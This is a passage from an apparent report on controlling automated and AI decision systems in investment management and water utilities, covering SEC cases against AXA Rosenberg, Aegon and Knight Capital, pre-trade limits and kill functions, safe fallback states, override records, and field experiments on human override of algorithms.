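The firm ran simulations before the launch, but the simulations missed the error, and nobody independently checked the programmers' code. An employee found the error in June 2009 while comparing the next version of the risk model with the live one, and he wanted to fix it immediately. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) recounts that Barr Rosenberg, the group's chairman and co-founder, told him and his colleagues to keep quiet about it and leave the correction until the new version came out. According to the order, Rosenberg also led a small informal group, the only people with full access to the code.

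The investment committee approved the correction on 24 September 2009, but some of its members didn't know that the model had an error or that the change would fix it, so they could not ask what the error had cost clients. The firm had told clients that this committee reviewed changes to the model, but the SEC found that it rarely met.

Internal policy required staff to tell the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel about any control failure that cost $25,000 or more. This failure cost $216.8 million across 608 portfolios. The last portfolios received the correction in early November 2009, about two and a half years after the error began. An employee told the chief executive about it later that month, and clients learned of it in April 2010.

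The AXA Rosenberg companies repaid the whole loss and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and agreed to be barred from the industry. All settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2012) took no action against a senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive about the error and later cooperated with investigators. The agency described the cases as its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model. The settlement also required the firm to hire a consultant to review how it recorded errors and stored old versions of its code, which are needed to establish when an error began.

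### Aegon and Transamerica

AEGON USA Investment Management (AUIM), part of the Dutch insurer Aegon, had no properly tested version of its models to compare changes with. An analyst with a recent MBA and no experience managing portfolios built the models for 15 funds and strategies, which related Transamerica companies sold between 2011 and 2015. AUIM launched the funds and strategies without confirming that all the models worked, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of AEGON USA Investment Management, LLC* (2018).

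Several people could have stopped AUIM from launching an income fund before anyone had validated its model. Internal auditors reported in autumn 2011 that the firm had no formal controls on developing models, and two senior managers estimated that they could fix the problem by the end of March 2012. A risk employee warned that launching the fund before validation was "putting the cart before the horse". AUIM launched it anyway, and did not adopt a written validation policy until July 2013. It eventually found more than 50 errors, including a value of 1.77 that should have been 1.77%.

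The portfolio manager named in the income fund's prospectus had almost no role in running it. When he learned he had been named, he objected and asked the firm to remove him, but the chief investment officer declined. The analyst who ran the fund said on a podcast in 2012 that he had no power to override the model. However, he could change the model, so he had little need for that power.

AUIM stopped relying on the income fund's model in September 2013 without telling the fund's board, which had approved the fund on the understanding that a model would determine its investments. Switching off a model is also a change to the system, and in this case it replaced the process that investors had paid for.

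Another set of changes altered a value choice. Transamerica Asset Management, the funds' adviser, ran a fund that aimed to hold 35% in shares and stayed between 31% and 39%. In 2011 it widened the range to between 15% and 51% and added a rule that cut the holding when markets became volatile. These changes protected investors from losses, and also protected the insurers that had guaranteed some of them a minimum income. But investors who had paid extra for a chance of larger gains lost part of it. A further revision in 2012 applied to most of the portfolios with this rule. AUIM predicted that the revision would leave a fund with a 75% target holding an average of only 59% in shares.

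The funds' board had the authority to approve both changes and did so. But the prospectus given to investors mentioned only volatility "guidelines", and when AUIM discovered in October 2013 that it had tested and applied the revised rule incorrectly, neither company told the board. An owner who approves a change to a value choice needs to know who gains from it, and needs to be told if the tests turn out to be wrong.

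The four companies paid $97.6 million, made up of $53.3 million in disgorgement (money gained through the violations), $8 million in interest and a $36.3 million penalty, according to the SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors* (2018). These sums don't measure what investors lost. The release also announced settlements with two executives, former chief investment officer Bradley Beman and former director of new initiatives Kevin Giles, but no action against the analyst. It lists Beman's penalty as $65,000 and Giles's as $25,000, but the SEC's *In the Matter of Aegon USA Investment Management, LLC, et al* (2022) reverses these amounts. The 2022 source also reports that $93.1 million reached investors. The companies and both men settled without admitting or denying the findings.

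### Changes that nobody requests

A system that learns continuously adjusts its own parameters as data arrives, without any request from the asset manager, so after a year it may behave quite differently from the version the firm approved. The simplest control is to separate learning from use. The software trains a copy, a tester compares the copy with the live version, and the live version stays in use unchanged until someone approves the replacement.

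If conditions change too fast for that, the firm can approve a range for the numbers and freeze them when they reach its limits. The approver is approving every setting in the range, so they should see tests of the extremes. The range should stay fixed until the objective's owner agrees to widen it, or the software could drift as the manager's 10% steps did.

Learning from the organisation's own decisions causes another problem. Suppose the water company replaces most of its old iron mains in clay soil because the program ranks them as dangerous. Few of them are left to burst, so the next three years of records show few bursts in clay. Unless the analyst allows for the replacements, the retrained program could rank the remaining iron mains as safe. The code and the records contain no mistakes, and a test on recent data may miss the problem because that data has the same gap.

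When a model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can change the software overnight, and the customer may have no old version to restore. A contract can help by requiring the supplier to keep the customer on a set version, give notice and a description of each change, and keep the old version available while the customer tests the new one. Small customers may not be able to negotiate such terms.

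Customers can still test for changes themselves. A surveying firm that uses a hosted model to summarise leases could keep 200 leases with known answers and run them through the model every week. It should check which summaries are wrong as well as how many. If the model misreads six leases in January and six different ones in March, the score is 97% both times, even though the errors have changed. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the firm should run each lease several times before it concludes that an update caused the difference.

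Transamerica Financial Advisors, which sold strategies that relied on AUIM's models, missed a much plainer sign. In May 2014 AUIM asked the company to stop describing the process as "using a quantitative econometric model" and to refer instead to a mix of qualitative and quantitative factors. The company didn't ask why. The SEC found that it learned of the errors in August 2014, 11 months after AUIM stopped relying on the income fund's model. When a supplier changes how it describes a product, the customer should treat the new wording as a change request and test the product again.

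### When a correction is urgent

Formal approval also slows corrections. AXA Rosenberg's error cost clients about $7 million a month on average, so a two-week approval process would have cost them more than $3 million. A good correction can also wait behind trivial requests, and staff who expect a long wait may not report a small error.

At AXA Rosenberg, though, approval caused little of the delay. The committee authorised the correction on 24 September, and the US portfolios had it by the end of that month. Most of the delay in the three months before that came from Rosenberg wanting to wait. AUIM also gained little time by skipping validation, since its income fund had no validated model until May 2014, about two and a half years after launch.

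A firm with a slow committee needs a faster route for emergencies. It can let one authorised person restrict the system immediately by stopping it, tightening a limit or restoring the last approved version. That person tells the approver at once, the independent test follows, and the emergency change expires after, say, five working days unless someone approves it. Higher limits, new formulas and wider uses would have to go through the full process.

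Making the system do less isn't always safe. A rebalancing program that stops during a crash leaves the pension scheme with whatever mix of shares and bonds it holds at that moment. Restoring AXA Rosenberg's pre-2007 risk model in 2009 would have meant trading on a model more than two years out of date. A firm therefore has to test its fallback before an emergency and retest it whenever the live system changes substantially.

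People who dislike the ordinary approval process may also be tempted to use the emergency route instead, so the firm should count how often they use it. If a third of all changes are emergencies, either the system is unstable or the ordinary process is too slow. A water company that decides once a year which mains to work on should need the emergency route much less often than a fund that trades every day.

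## Overriding and stopping the system

Changing a program affects only its later decisions. Someone who disagrees with a decision it has just made needs to override it by rejecting or altering a recommendation, reversing an action or halting the whole system. Different people may hold these four powers. Each cell below lists the pension scheme first and the water company second.

| Power | Who usually holds it | What the person needs to know | Time available |
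|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a recommendation | Portfolio manager; asset planner | The reasons for it, and any facts the program lacks | Until the order goes out; weeks or months |
| Alter a recommendation | The same people, within limits the owner sets | Also how the change affects the rest of the portfolio or budget | The same |
| Reverse an action | Portfolio manager with dealers; operations manager with site crews | What has already happened and what undoing it would cost | Prices move every second; a dug trench stays dug |
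| Halt the system | Trader in charge or risk staff; duty engineer | Signs of a malfunction, and what a halt would leave unfinished | Seconds or minutes for both |

Even when rejecting a recommendation seems cautious, it means accepting whatever happens by default. If the manager rejects the £4.8 million sale of shares, the pension scheme keeps about 64% of its money in shares, more than the trustees permit.

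The power to alter a trade gives the manager even more discretion. Cutting the sale to £480,000 would look like compliance but would also leave the scheme above the trustees' 63% limit. The trustees can prevent this by requiring any altered trade to bring shares back within the permitted range, which here means selling at least £1.44 million.

Reversing an action rarely restores the earlier position. If the manager sells £4.8 million of shares by mistake and the price rises 2% before the scheme buys them back, the mistake costs £96,000 plus dealing charges.

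### Limits, alerts and the kill function

Trading software can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to detect the problem, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Automatic limits therefore have to act first. Article 15 of Regulation 2017/589, set out in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), requires four kinds of check before an order reaches the market:

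- price collars, which block orders too far from a set price;
- a maximum value for each order;
- a maximum number of shares or other units in each order;
- a maximum number of messages, including changes and cancellations.

The firm must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches that limit, the trading system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. ESMA (2026) says it issued its briefing on algorithmic trading partly because national supervisors in the EU have differed in how they oversee pre-trade controls.

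A person can also override a limit, which lets the system do more instead of less. Article 15 allows this only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk management function must verify the request and a designated individual must authorise it. It makes sense to require more people to release an order than to stop one, because wrongly releasing an order can do far more damage than wrongly delaying it.

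Temporarily raising a limit carries a similar risk. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, asks firms in its *Market Access Rule* guidance whether they use automated controls to restore credit limits after a one-off change. If a broker raises a client's limit from $5 million to $20 million for an afternoon and forgets to lower it, the client's next malfunction can do four times as much damage.

Under Article 16, both the trader in charge of an algorithm and risk staff who don't report to that trader must monitor it in real time. Their systems must generate an alert within five seconds of the triggering event. In the SEC's example, $30 million of orders would go out in those five seconds, and another $180 million if a person then took half a minute to react. Alerts are useful for problems that don't breach the limits, but they can't replace the limits.

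The last control is the kill function. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which lets staff cancel one algorithm's orders without cancelling the rest.

The kill function cancels outstanding orders, but it does not reverse completed trades or in itself prevent the program from sending new orders. Article 14 therefore separately requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and for managing the orders and positions that remain.

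Article 12 gives the firm the power to use the kill function without naming who may use it. Under Article 14, the firm must have a policy on using the kill function, which is the natural place to name who may use it on each shift. The firm must also train staff in its continuity arrangements and test those arrangements every year. It must check that its controls, including the kill function, still work at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

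### The US market access rule

Asset managers often reach an exchange through a broker, so the broker can stop their orders too. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to have controls that can do this. Before the rule took effect in 2011, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier without any checks, a practice known as "naked access". The SEC found that some of these brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

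The rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be wrong. These checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund that uses the broker's connection can't raise its own limit when the broker's system blocks an order. Without that condition, a fund whose algorithm was malfunctioning could switch off the protection against it.

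As a narrow exception, a broker can give control over specific regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but only if that customer is better placed to carry them out and isn't trading for its own account, according to the National Law Review. Brokers can also use another company's risk software, provided they keep exclusive control of it and don't rely solely on the supplier's assurance that it works.

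Each year the broker must review whether its controls are effective. The chief executive must then certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place. The SEC treats this certification as separate from the one FINRA already requires, although a firm can build on the same process.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading volume in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

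In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg used a counter to detect when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the router and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. On that server, the flag would still start Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should.

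Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled orders correctly while the eighth kept sending them. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short.

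Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the firm had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders, and the monitoring screen did not show it. If the positions grew at a steady rate and all went through that account, the account passed its limit in less than a second. An automatic block could have stopped the orders almost immediately, whereas the people watching had to remember the limit, notice the breach and work out where the trades came from.

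Knight's technology staff also had no procedure for stopping the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well. One trading group at Knight had strategies that shut down automatically when they breached profit-and-loss limits, so the firm already knew how to build such a control.

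Knight's loss of $460 million averages about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. The loss may not have grown evenly, since it also depended on the prices at which Knight got out of its positions. As a rough guide, though, disconnecting the router ten minutes earlier would have saved about $100 million, even if nobody yet knew what was wrong.

Less than five months earlier, in March 2012, Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certification. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the market access rule, when it should have said that the controls and procedures did comply. The chief executive didn't notice this drafting error. The supporting report, with certifications from eight senior employees, contained a similar error.

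Knight's reviews had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so the chief executive was certifying controls that nobody had properly assessed. This was a more serious problem than the wording, because better wording would not have stopped the router. Knight had reason to assess the controls after October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks mistakenly traded using test data, but the firm fixed only that particular problem.

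Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The trading loss was about 38 times larger, so avoiding such a loss was a stronger reason for Knight to have good controls than avoiding the penalty.

### Ten UK trading firms in 2025

In the UK, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten of the principal trading firms it examined, which trade with their own money. Many ran these controls on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. Knight's router had no adequate check before orders left the firm. The review is more favourable overall than the CFA Institute article's brief summary suggests.

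The weaknesses mainly concerned people. Some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned the pre-trade and post-trade controls. Some firms' lists of algorithms didn't identify who was allowed to operate them, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of the controls. A firm with those gaps might block a bad order automatically but waste time finding someone with the authority to stop the program after a less obvious fault.

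The FCA asked two of the ten firms it reviewed for attestations (formal statements about their progress), according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review contains no finding on kill functions. It is weak evidence about asset managers because it covers a small group of specialist firms, and some asset managers trade by algorithm only occasionally.

### Planning pipes and running pumps

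A water company has months to reconsider a plan to replace a main, but running pumps, valves and treatment works is much more like trading, because a wrong setting can cause harm within minutes.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary joint guidance from nine security agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

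The guidance is less strict about AI that only advises. If AI predicts when a generator will need maintenance, for example, engineers can put its recommendations through their existing change process. CISA urges caution with AI that directly controls equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It advises limiting how much AI controls equipment without a human in the loop. Operators should build in points where a person has to step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold. The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

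CISA recommends being able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. Suppose AI sets the speed of a water company's pumps to save electricity. If pressure falls below a set level, an ordinary controller can take over and keep it within a fixed range. If the controller fails too, staff run the pumps by hand. Operators should set these thresholds beforehand and include the steps for bypassing the AI in their safety procedures. When they buy equipment with built-in AI, the contract should let them switch the AI off.

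Manual fallback depends on having enough people. If the company has 200 pumping stations and six operators on duty, the operators could easily take over one station. But if the AI failed at all 200, each operator would have about 33 to deal with, and at ten minutes per station the last would wait more than five hours. The company therefore needs the conventional controllers for a failure that affects every site.

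Staff also need to keep the skills to operate equipment without AI, which CISA warns they may lose if they rely on it. CISA suggests training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. Regular practice on manual control would show whether the fallback still works before it is needed in an emergency.

### When stopping causes harm

Stopping a trading program halfway through a plan can expose the client to a risk that the plan was meant to remove. Suppose the pension scheme's manager uses a program to buy £20 million of American shares and to sell dollar futures, a position that protects the scheme by gaining value if the dollar falls. Someone uses the kill function after the program has bought the shares but before it has sold the futures. The scheme now holds the shares without the protection, and if the dollar then falls 3%, it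 loses £600,000 that the futures would have covered.

Article 14 deals with part of this problem by requiring firms to be able to shut down their algorithms without creating disorderly trading conditions. In this example, a dealer would need to know immediately that the futures were missing and have the authority to sell them by hand.

In a water main, stopping too quickly can burst the pipe. When a valve shuts suddenly, the moving water has to stop, which sends a wave of pressure along the main. The rise in pressure is approximately

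density of water × speed of the wave × change in the water's speed

Suddenly stopping water that flows at 1 metre a second, in a main where pressure waves travel at 1,000 metres a second, raises the pressure by 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1 million pascals, or 10 bar (water density × wave speed × change in flow speed). A main that normally runs at 5 bar would briefly reach 15. If the main is 3 kilometres long, the wave takes six seconds to reach the far end and return, and a valve that closes faster than that causes the full rise. An emergency stop should therefore close the valve slowly, though even a slow closure may cut off a hospital's water.

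Engineers plan for a stop by choosing a safe state, a condition in which equipment can be left without causing harm. The safe state depends on the asset and sometimes on the weather, so both the software and the duty engineer need a more specific instruction than "off". A closed spillway gate on a dam is safe in a dry month but could endanger the dam in a flood, while opening the gate fully could flood the houses downstream.

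False alarms make it harder to decide whether to override or stop the system. Suppose a system malfunctions in one hour out of every 1,000. Its alarm sounds in 95% of the hours with a fault and 1% of those without. Over 100,000 hours, there would be 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of alarms would indicate a real fault. CISA advises operators to understand how false alarms compare with real faults.

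Whether a 9% chance justifies a halt depends on what waiting costs. Let *p* be the chance that the fault is real, *C* the cost of stopping, *L* the loss per minute from a real fault and *t* the minutes needed to check. If the fault is real, the operator will have to stop anyway after checking. Stopping immediately is then cheaper on average when

p > C ÷ (C + L × t)

Suppose a needless halt costs a broker $1 million, a real fault loses $10 million a minute, as Knight's did, and checking takes ten minutes. The broker should stop trading if the chance of a real fault is above about 1%, so at 9% it should stop before investigating. Now suppose needlessly stopping a pump costs £50,000 in lost supply, a real fault does £500 of damage a minute, and checking takes 20 minutes. The company should stop the pump immediately only if the chance of a real fault is above 83%, so at 9% it should keep the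 pump running while an engineer checks it.

The formula counts only money. If the fault could injure someone, the company should set the threshold much lower, or stop the system without any calculation. It should do this work in advance, because a duty engineer responding to an alarm has no time to estimate four numbers.

### Recording an override

Overrides should be recorded so that someone can later check whether they were justified. In its May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, calls for institutions to record and analyse every override. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for decisions that affect individuals, not a test of legal compliance, but most of it would also suit managing a portfolio or a pipe network.

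A useful record has five parts, shown here with invented entries.

| Part | Pension scheme | Water company |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Portfolio manager, 4 March, 10:15 | Asset planner, 12 May |
| Recommendation | Sell £4.8 million of shares and buy bonds | Replace the main in Mill Road this year |
| Replacement | Sell the shares, but keep £3 million of the proceeds in cash | Replace it next year and do another main first |
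| Reason | A £3 million payment is due on 28 March, and the program has no data on it | The council will dig up the road next spring |
| Later review | 5 April: payment made; add planned payments to the data | Next June: did the council dig, and did the main burst first? |

The recorded reason for an override has to be specific enough for a reviewer to check. A reviewer can check whether a payment was due on 28 March, but "professional judgement" would fit any override. The record should also include the software version, since a later update may have fixed the problem. CISA recommends giving AI its own identity in the logs, separate from human users, so that a reviewer can tell whether a person or the software changed a setting. After a halt, the record should also include who restarted the system and why they thought it was safe.

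Someone other than the planner who made an override should review it, based on what the planner knew at the time. If the main in Mill Road had a 10% chance of bursting and bursts after the planner postpones work on it, the planner may still have made a sensible choice. To work out whether overrides improve results overall, reviewers also need records of the recommendations that people accepted.

Reviewers should also look for recurring reasons for overrides. If managers keep overriding sales because of payments missing from the program's data, the firm should add them. The EDPS advises against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. For ordinary decisions, it suggests checking a fixed share of the logs, such as 10%, and including different kinds of outcome in the sample.

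The checklist also includes a formal "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. In the broker's example above, stopping was the right response to every alarm, even though about nine in ten would turn out to be false. If the firm blamed its staff for stopping the system on false alarms, they would have good reason to wait when a real one came.

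## Whether human override improves decisions

A single organisation may make too few overrides in a year to tell whether they help. Field experiments provide better evidence because researchers can let some people at a working company override the software and prevent others from doing so. The results depend on the quality of the software as well as on the people using it.

A reviewer can leave a wrong recommendation alone or spoil a right one. Suppose a program is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *h* of the wrong recommendations but spoils a share *f* of the right ones. The error rate after review is

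e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

| Program's error rate | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 50% | 5% | 5.9% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows, but their overrides slightly improve the weaker program's results and almost triple the better program's errors. An organisation that has found overrides helpful should therefore check again after it upgrades the software.

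### Spare parts

The closest evidence for physical assets comes from two field experiments at companies that stock spare parts, which had opposite results. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, a car parts retailer let its merchants override a data-driven tool's decisions, and the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele studied a spare parts chain whose merchants could change the demand forecast used by an inventory algorithm. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than under automation alone.

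Merchants may know things about demand without being good at working out how much stock a forecast calls for. That would explain both results, but the experiments don't prove it because they also used different tools. In both experiments, merchants did best with products whose sales were still growing, which give a program little sales history to learn from.

The chain's experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. According to the web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, the merchants changed the forecast for about 80% of established products. Most of those changes earned nothing. The 10% of products that had made the most money the year before accounted for 66% of the total gain from overrides, and the top 30% accounted for 107%, because overrides lost money on some of the other products. The chain might have done slightly better by letting merchants adjust only that top 30%, which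 would also have saved them a lot of work. But the researchers identified these groups after the experiment, so another company would need to test the idea on its own products.

The appendix also shows why a well-informed merchant can still make a forecast worse. If ε is the program's forecast error and η is the merchant's adjustment, the variance of the final error (how widely the errors spread) is

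σ²(ε) + σ²(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The first term is the spread of the program's errors, and the second is the spread of the adjustments. The covariance in the last term is negative if merchants tend to cut forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Adjustments help only if the last term outweighs the second. At the chain, the second term added about 2,360 and the last removed about 4,130, so the variance fell by about 1,770. Merchants who were right about half as often could have increased the variance.

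Other companies have had more mixed results. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of products. Cutting a forecast usually helped, especially when the cut was large, but raising one was more likely to do harm.

More information doesn't always help. In two experiments in *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, forecasters received a statistical forecast, the average increase in sales from past promotions, and other details about the promotion. The other details distracted them from the average, which would have been a better guide.

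The benefit of discretion also depends on what it is compared with. Columbia Business School's *dealing data* describes a company that let its sales staff vary prices locally. Analysts estimated that centrally optimised prices for each market could have raised profits by up to 27% more than the staff did. Staff who improve on a crude system may be making up for faults that the company could fix.

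A water company that stocks spare pumps faces a similar forecasting problem, but running out can cost it far more than a lost sale. Its planners may be right to hold more pumps than an accurate forecast predicts it will need.

### Lending

Lenders, like asset managers, choose how to divide limited money between risky uses. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with a credit-scoring company whose customers were suppliers that sold to other businesses on credit. The sample had 428 of these lenders and nearly 500,000 borrowers. A randomly chosen half of the lenders got a slider that let them raise or lower the model's recommended credit line, while the rest kept the standard platform. One of the researchers sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

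Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18% more than lenders without it. Their borrowers' later payments and credit scores also improved more. The improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms that had neither public accounts nor social media pages. The slider made no measurable difference for borrowers whose public information was available to the model.

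Where many lenders were competing for the same borrower, the slider led to worse credit risk but more future sales. Costello and colleagues suggest that lenders knowingly accepted the extra risk to win business. The study covered only five months, from October 2018 to February 2019, which is too short to show whether the sales were worth the risk. Even the lenders without a slider often departed from the model, so the experiment only compares more discretion with less.

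In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams describe a randomised experiment they ran at a large American car lender to test replacing people altogether. CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences* reports that it covered 2 million loan applications in 40 states, and that loans approved by machine performed better than those approved by people. This result differs from the slider study's but doesn't contradict it, because a program can beat a person who works alone and still benefit from that person's corrections in a few unusual cases.

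Chen, Cheng and colleagues (*The Value of Man in AI + Man*, 2025) examined those corrections at a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a database, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. Slides from a conference *Discussion* of the study give examples of soft information from the officers' written comments, such as family support for the business and explanations for a lawsuit.

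How a company asks people to use AI also affects their decisions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports an experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations rather than accept them automatically.

Questioning the AI won't make decisions fairer if staff think their employer wants something else. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) summarises experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests first.

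### Investment advice and portfolios

In robo-advice, a human with the final say can affect both the advice and whether the customer takes it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* at a large European savings bank, where customers received investment advice either from AI alone or from AI and a banker who could change it. The concern that bankers would override good advice did not hold in this setting. That is reassuring for a pension scheme that wants a person to check its program's proposals, though advising individual savers is a different job from managing £100 million.

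It is much harder to measure whether a portfolio manager's overrides help. Suppose they add 0.5 percentage points a year on average, but the gap between the manager's return and the program's varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average gain would have to be about twice its standard error to be distinguishable from luck:

0.5 = 2 × 3 ÷ √n, so n = 144 years

No manager has a record that long. A firm can learn faster by scoring many separate overrides, such as 500 decisions about individual shares, provided they don't all depend on the same bet. It can also keep a paper portfolio that follows every recommendation and compare it with the real one. The paper portfolio will look slightly too good unless the firm deducts realistic dealing costs.

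Because of this difficulty, a manager can blame a bad year of overrides on luck, and the program's supplier can do the same for a bad year of recommendations. A firm should therefore decide beforehand which overrides it will count and over what period.

### Too much distrust and too much trust

Earlier laboratory experiments found that people abandon software too readily. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that participants who had seen an algorithm make forecasting mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this reluctance algorithm aversion.

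The same researchers found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. A pension scheme could apply this by letting its manager alter each recommended trade by a few per cent. The manager might then follow the program more closely than if the only choices were to accept or ignore it.

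People with the power to override may use it too often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. An average across all the judges would hide the few who did better. An asset manager could likewise compare its staff's overrides person by person, as long as each person has made enough of them.

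The opposite mistake is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer recommends without looking for evidence against it. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. In another study, of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, incorrect recommendations did more damage when they came with simple, easily understood explanations. An engineer who sees "old iron pipe in clay soil" beside a high ranking may similarly be convinced without checking whether the pipe is iron.

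*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, statistically combines 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was small but statistically significant, at 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations also tended to show gains when the person was better than the AI, and losses when the AI was better.

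The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's models. The newer lending and advice studies mostly refine its result rather than overturn it, by showing which information and incentives let people improve on a good model. These newer studies don't test people who supervise an agent that trades or issues work orders by itself. For those systems, the arithmetic at the start of this section is a reason for caution about override, because a better model leaves a person fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil.

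### The Polish job centres

Poland's public employment service shows that a formal power to override an algorithm can have little effect. From 2014 the service used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, each entitled to different help. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the algorithm used 24 pieces of information, some from a computer-based interview. About two-thirds of people went into the middle group, which got most of the resources. Around 30% went into a group for people with serious difficulties such as disability or addiction, to whom job centres offered little in practice.

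Job centre staff could accept or reject each result. According to early statistics, they rejected just under 1 in 100. Most lacked time to consider the result in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. The EDPS adds that staff had too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Its report doesn't give the override rate.

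A low override rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped thinking. If a program is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would override 1% of its results. But in a government evaluation, 80% of Polish job centres said the system should change and 44% called it useless in their daily work. Staff with those views are unlikely to have agreed with 99% of its results.

The override rate may also miss some of the staff's influence. During the interview, staff had to match each open answer to a fixed option, such as one of 22 obstacles to finding work. A clerk who wanted a different result could have chosen a different option and then accepted the computer's decision. Water company staff could do the same by changing a pipe's recorded condition before the program ranks it. A reviewer should therefore check changes to inputs as well as formal overrides.

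Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, groups the influences on Polish staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Training people to resist automation bias would address only some of these influences. The contrast with the lending experiment supports her view. The scoring company invited the lenders who got a slider to apply their expertise, and nearly all of them started using it within a month. Polish staff formally had a similar power, but many had good reason not to use it.

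Poland's audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that its legal basis was unconstitutional. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019. Outside institutions corrected the problem, rather than the staff whose job was to catch individual mistakes.

### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

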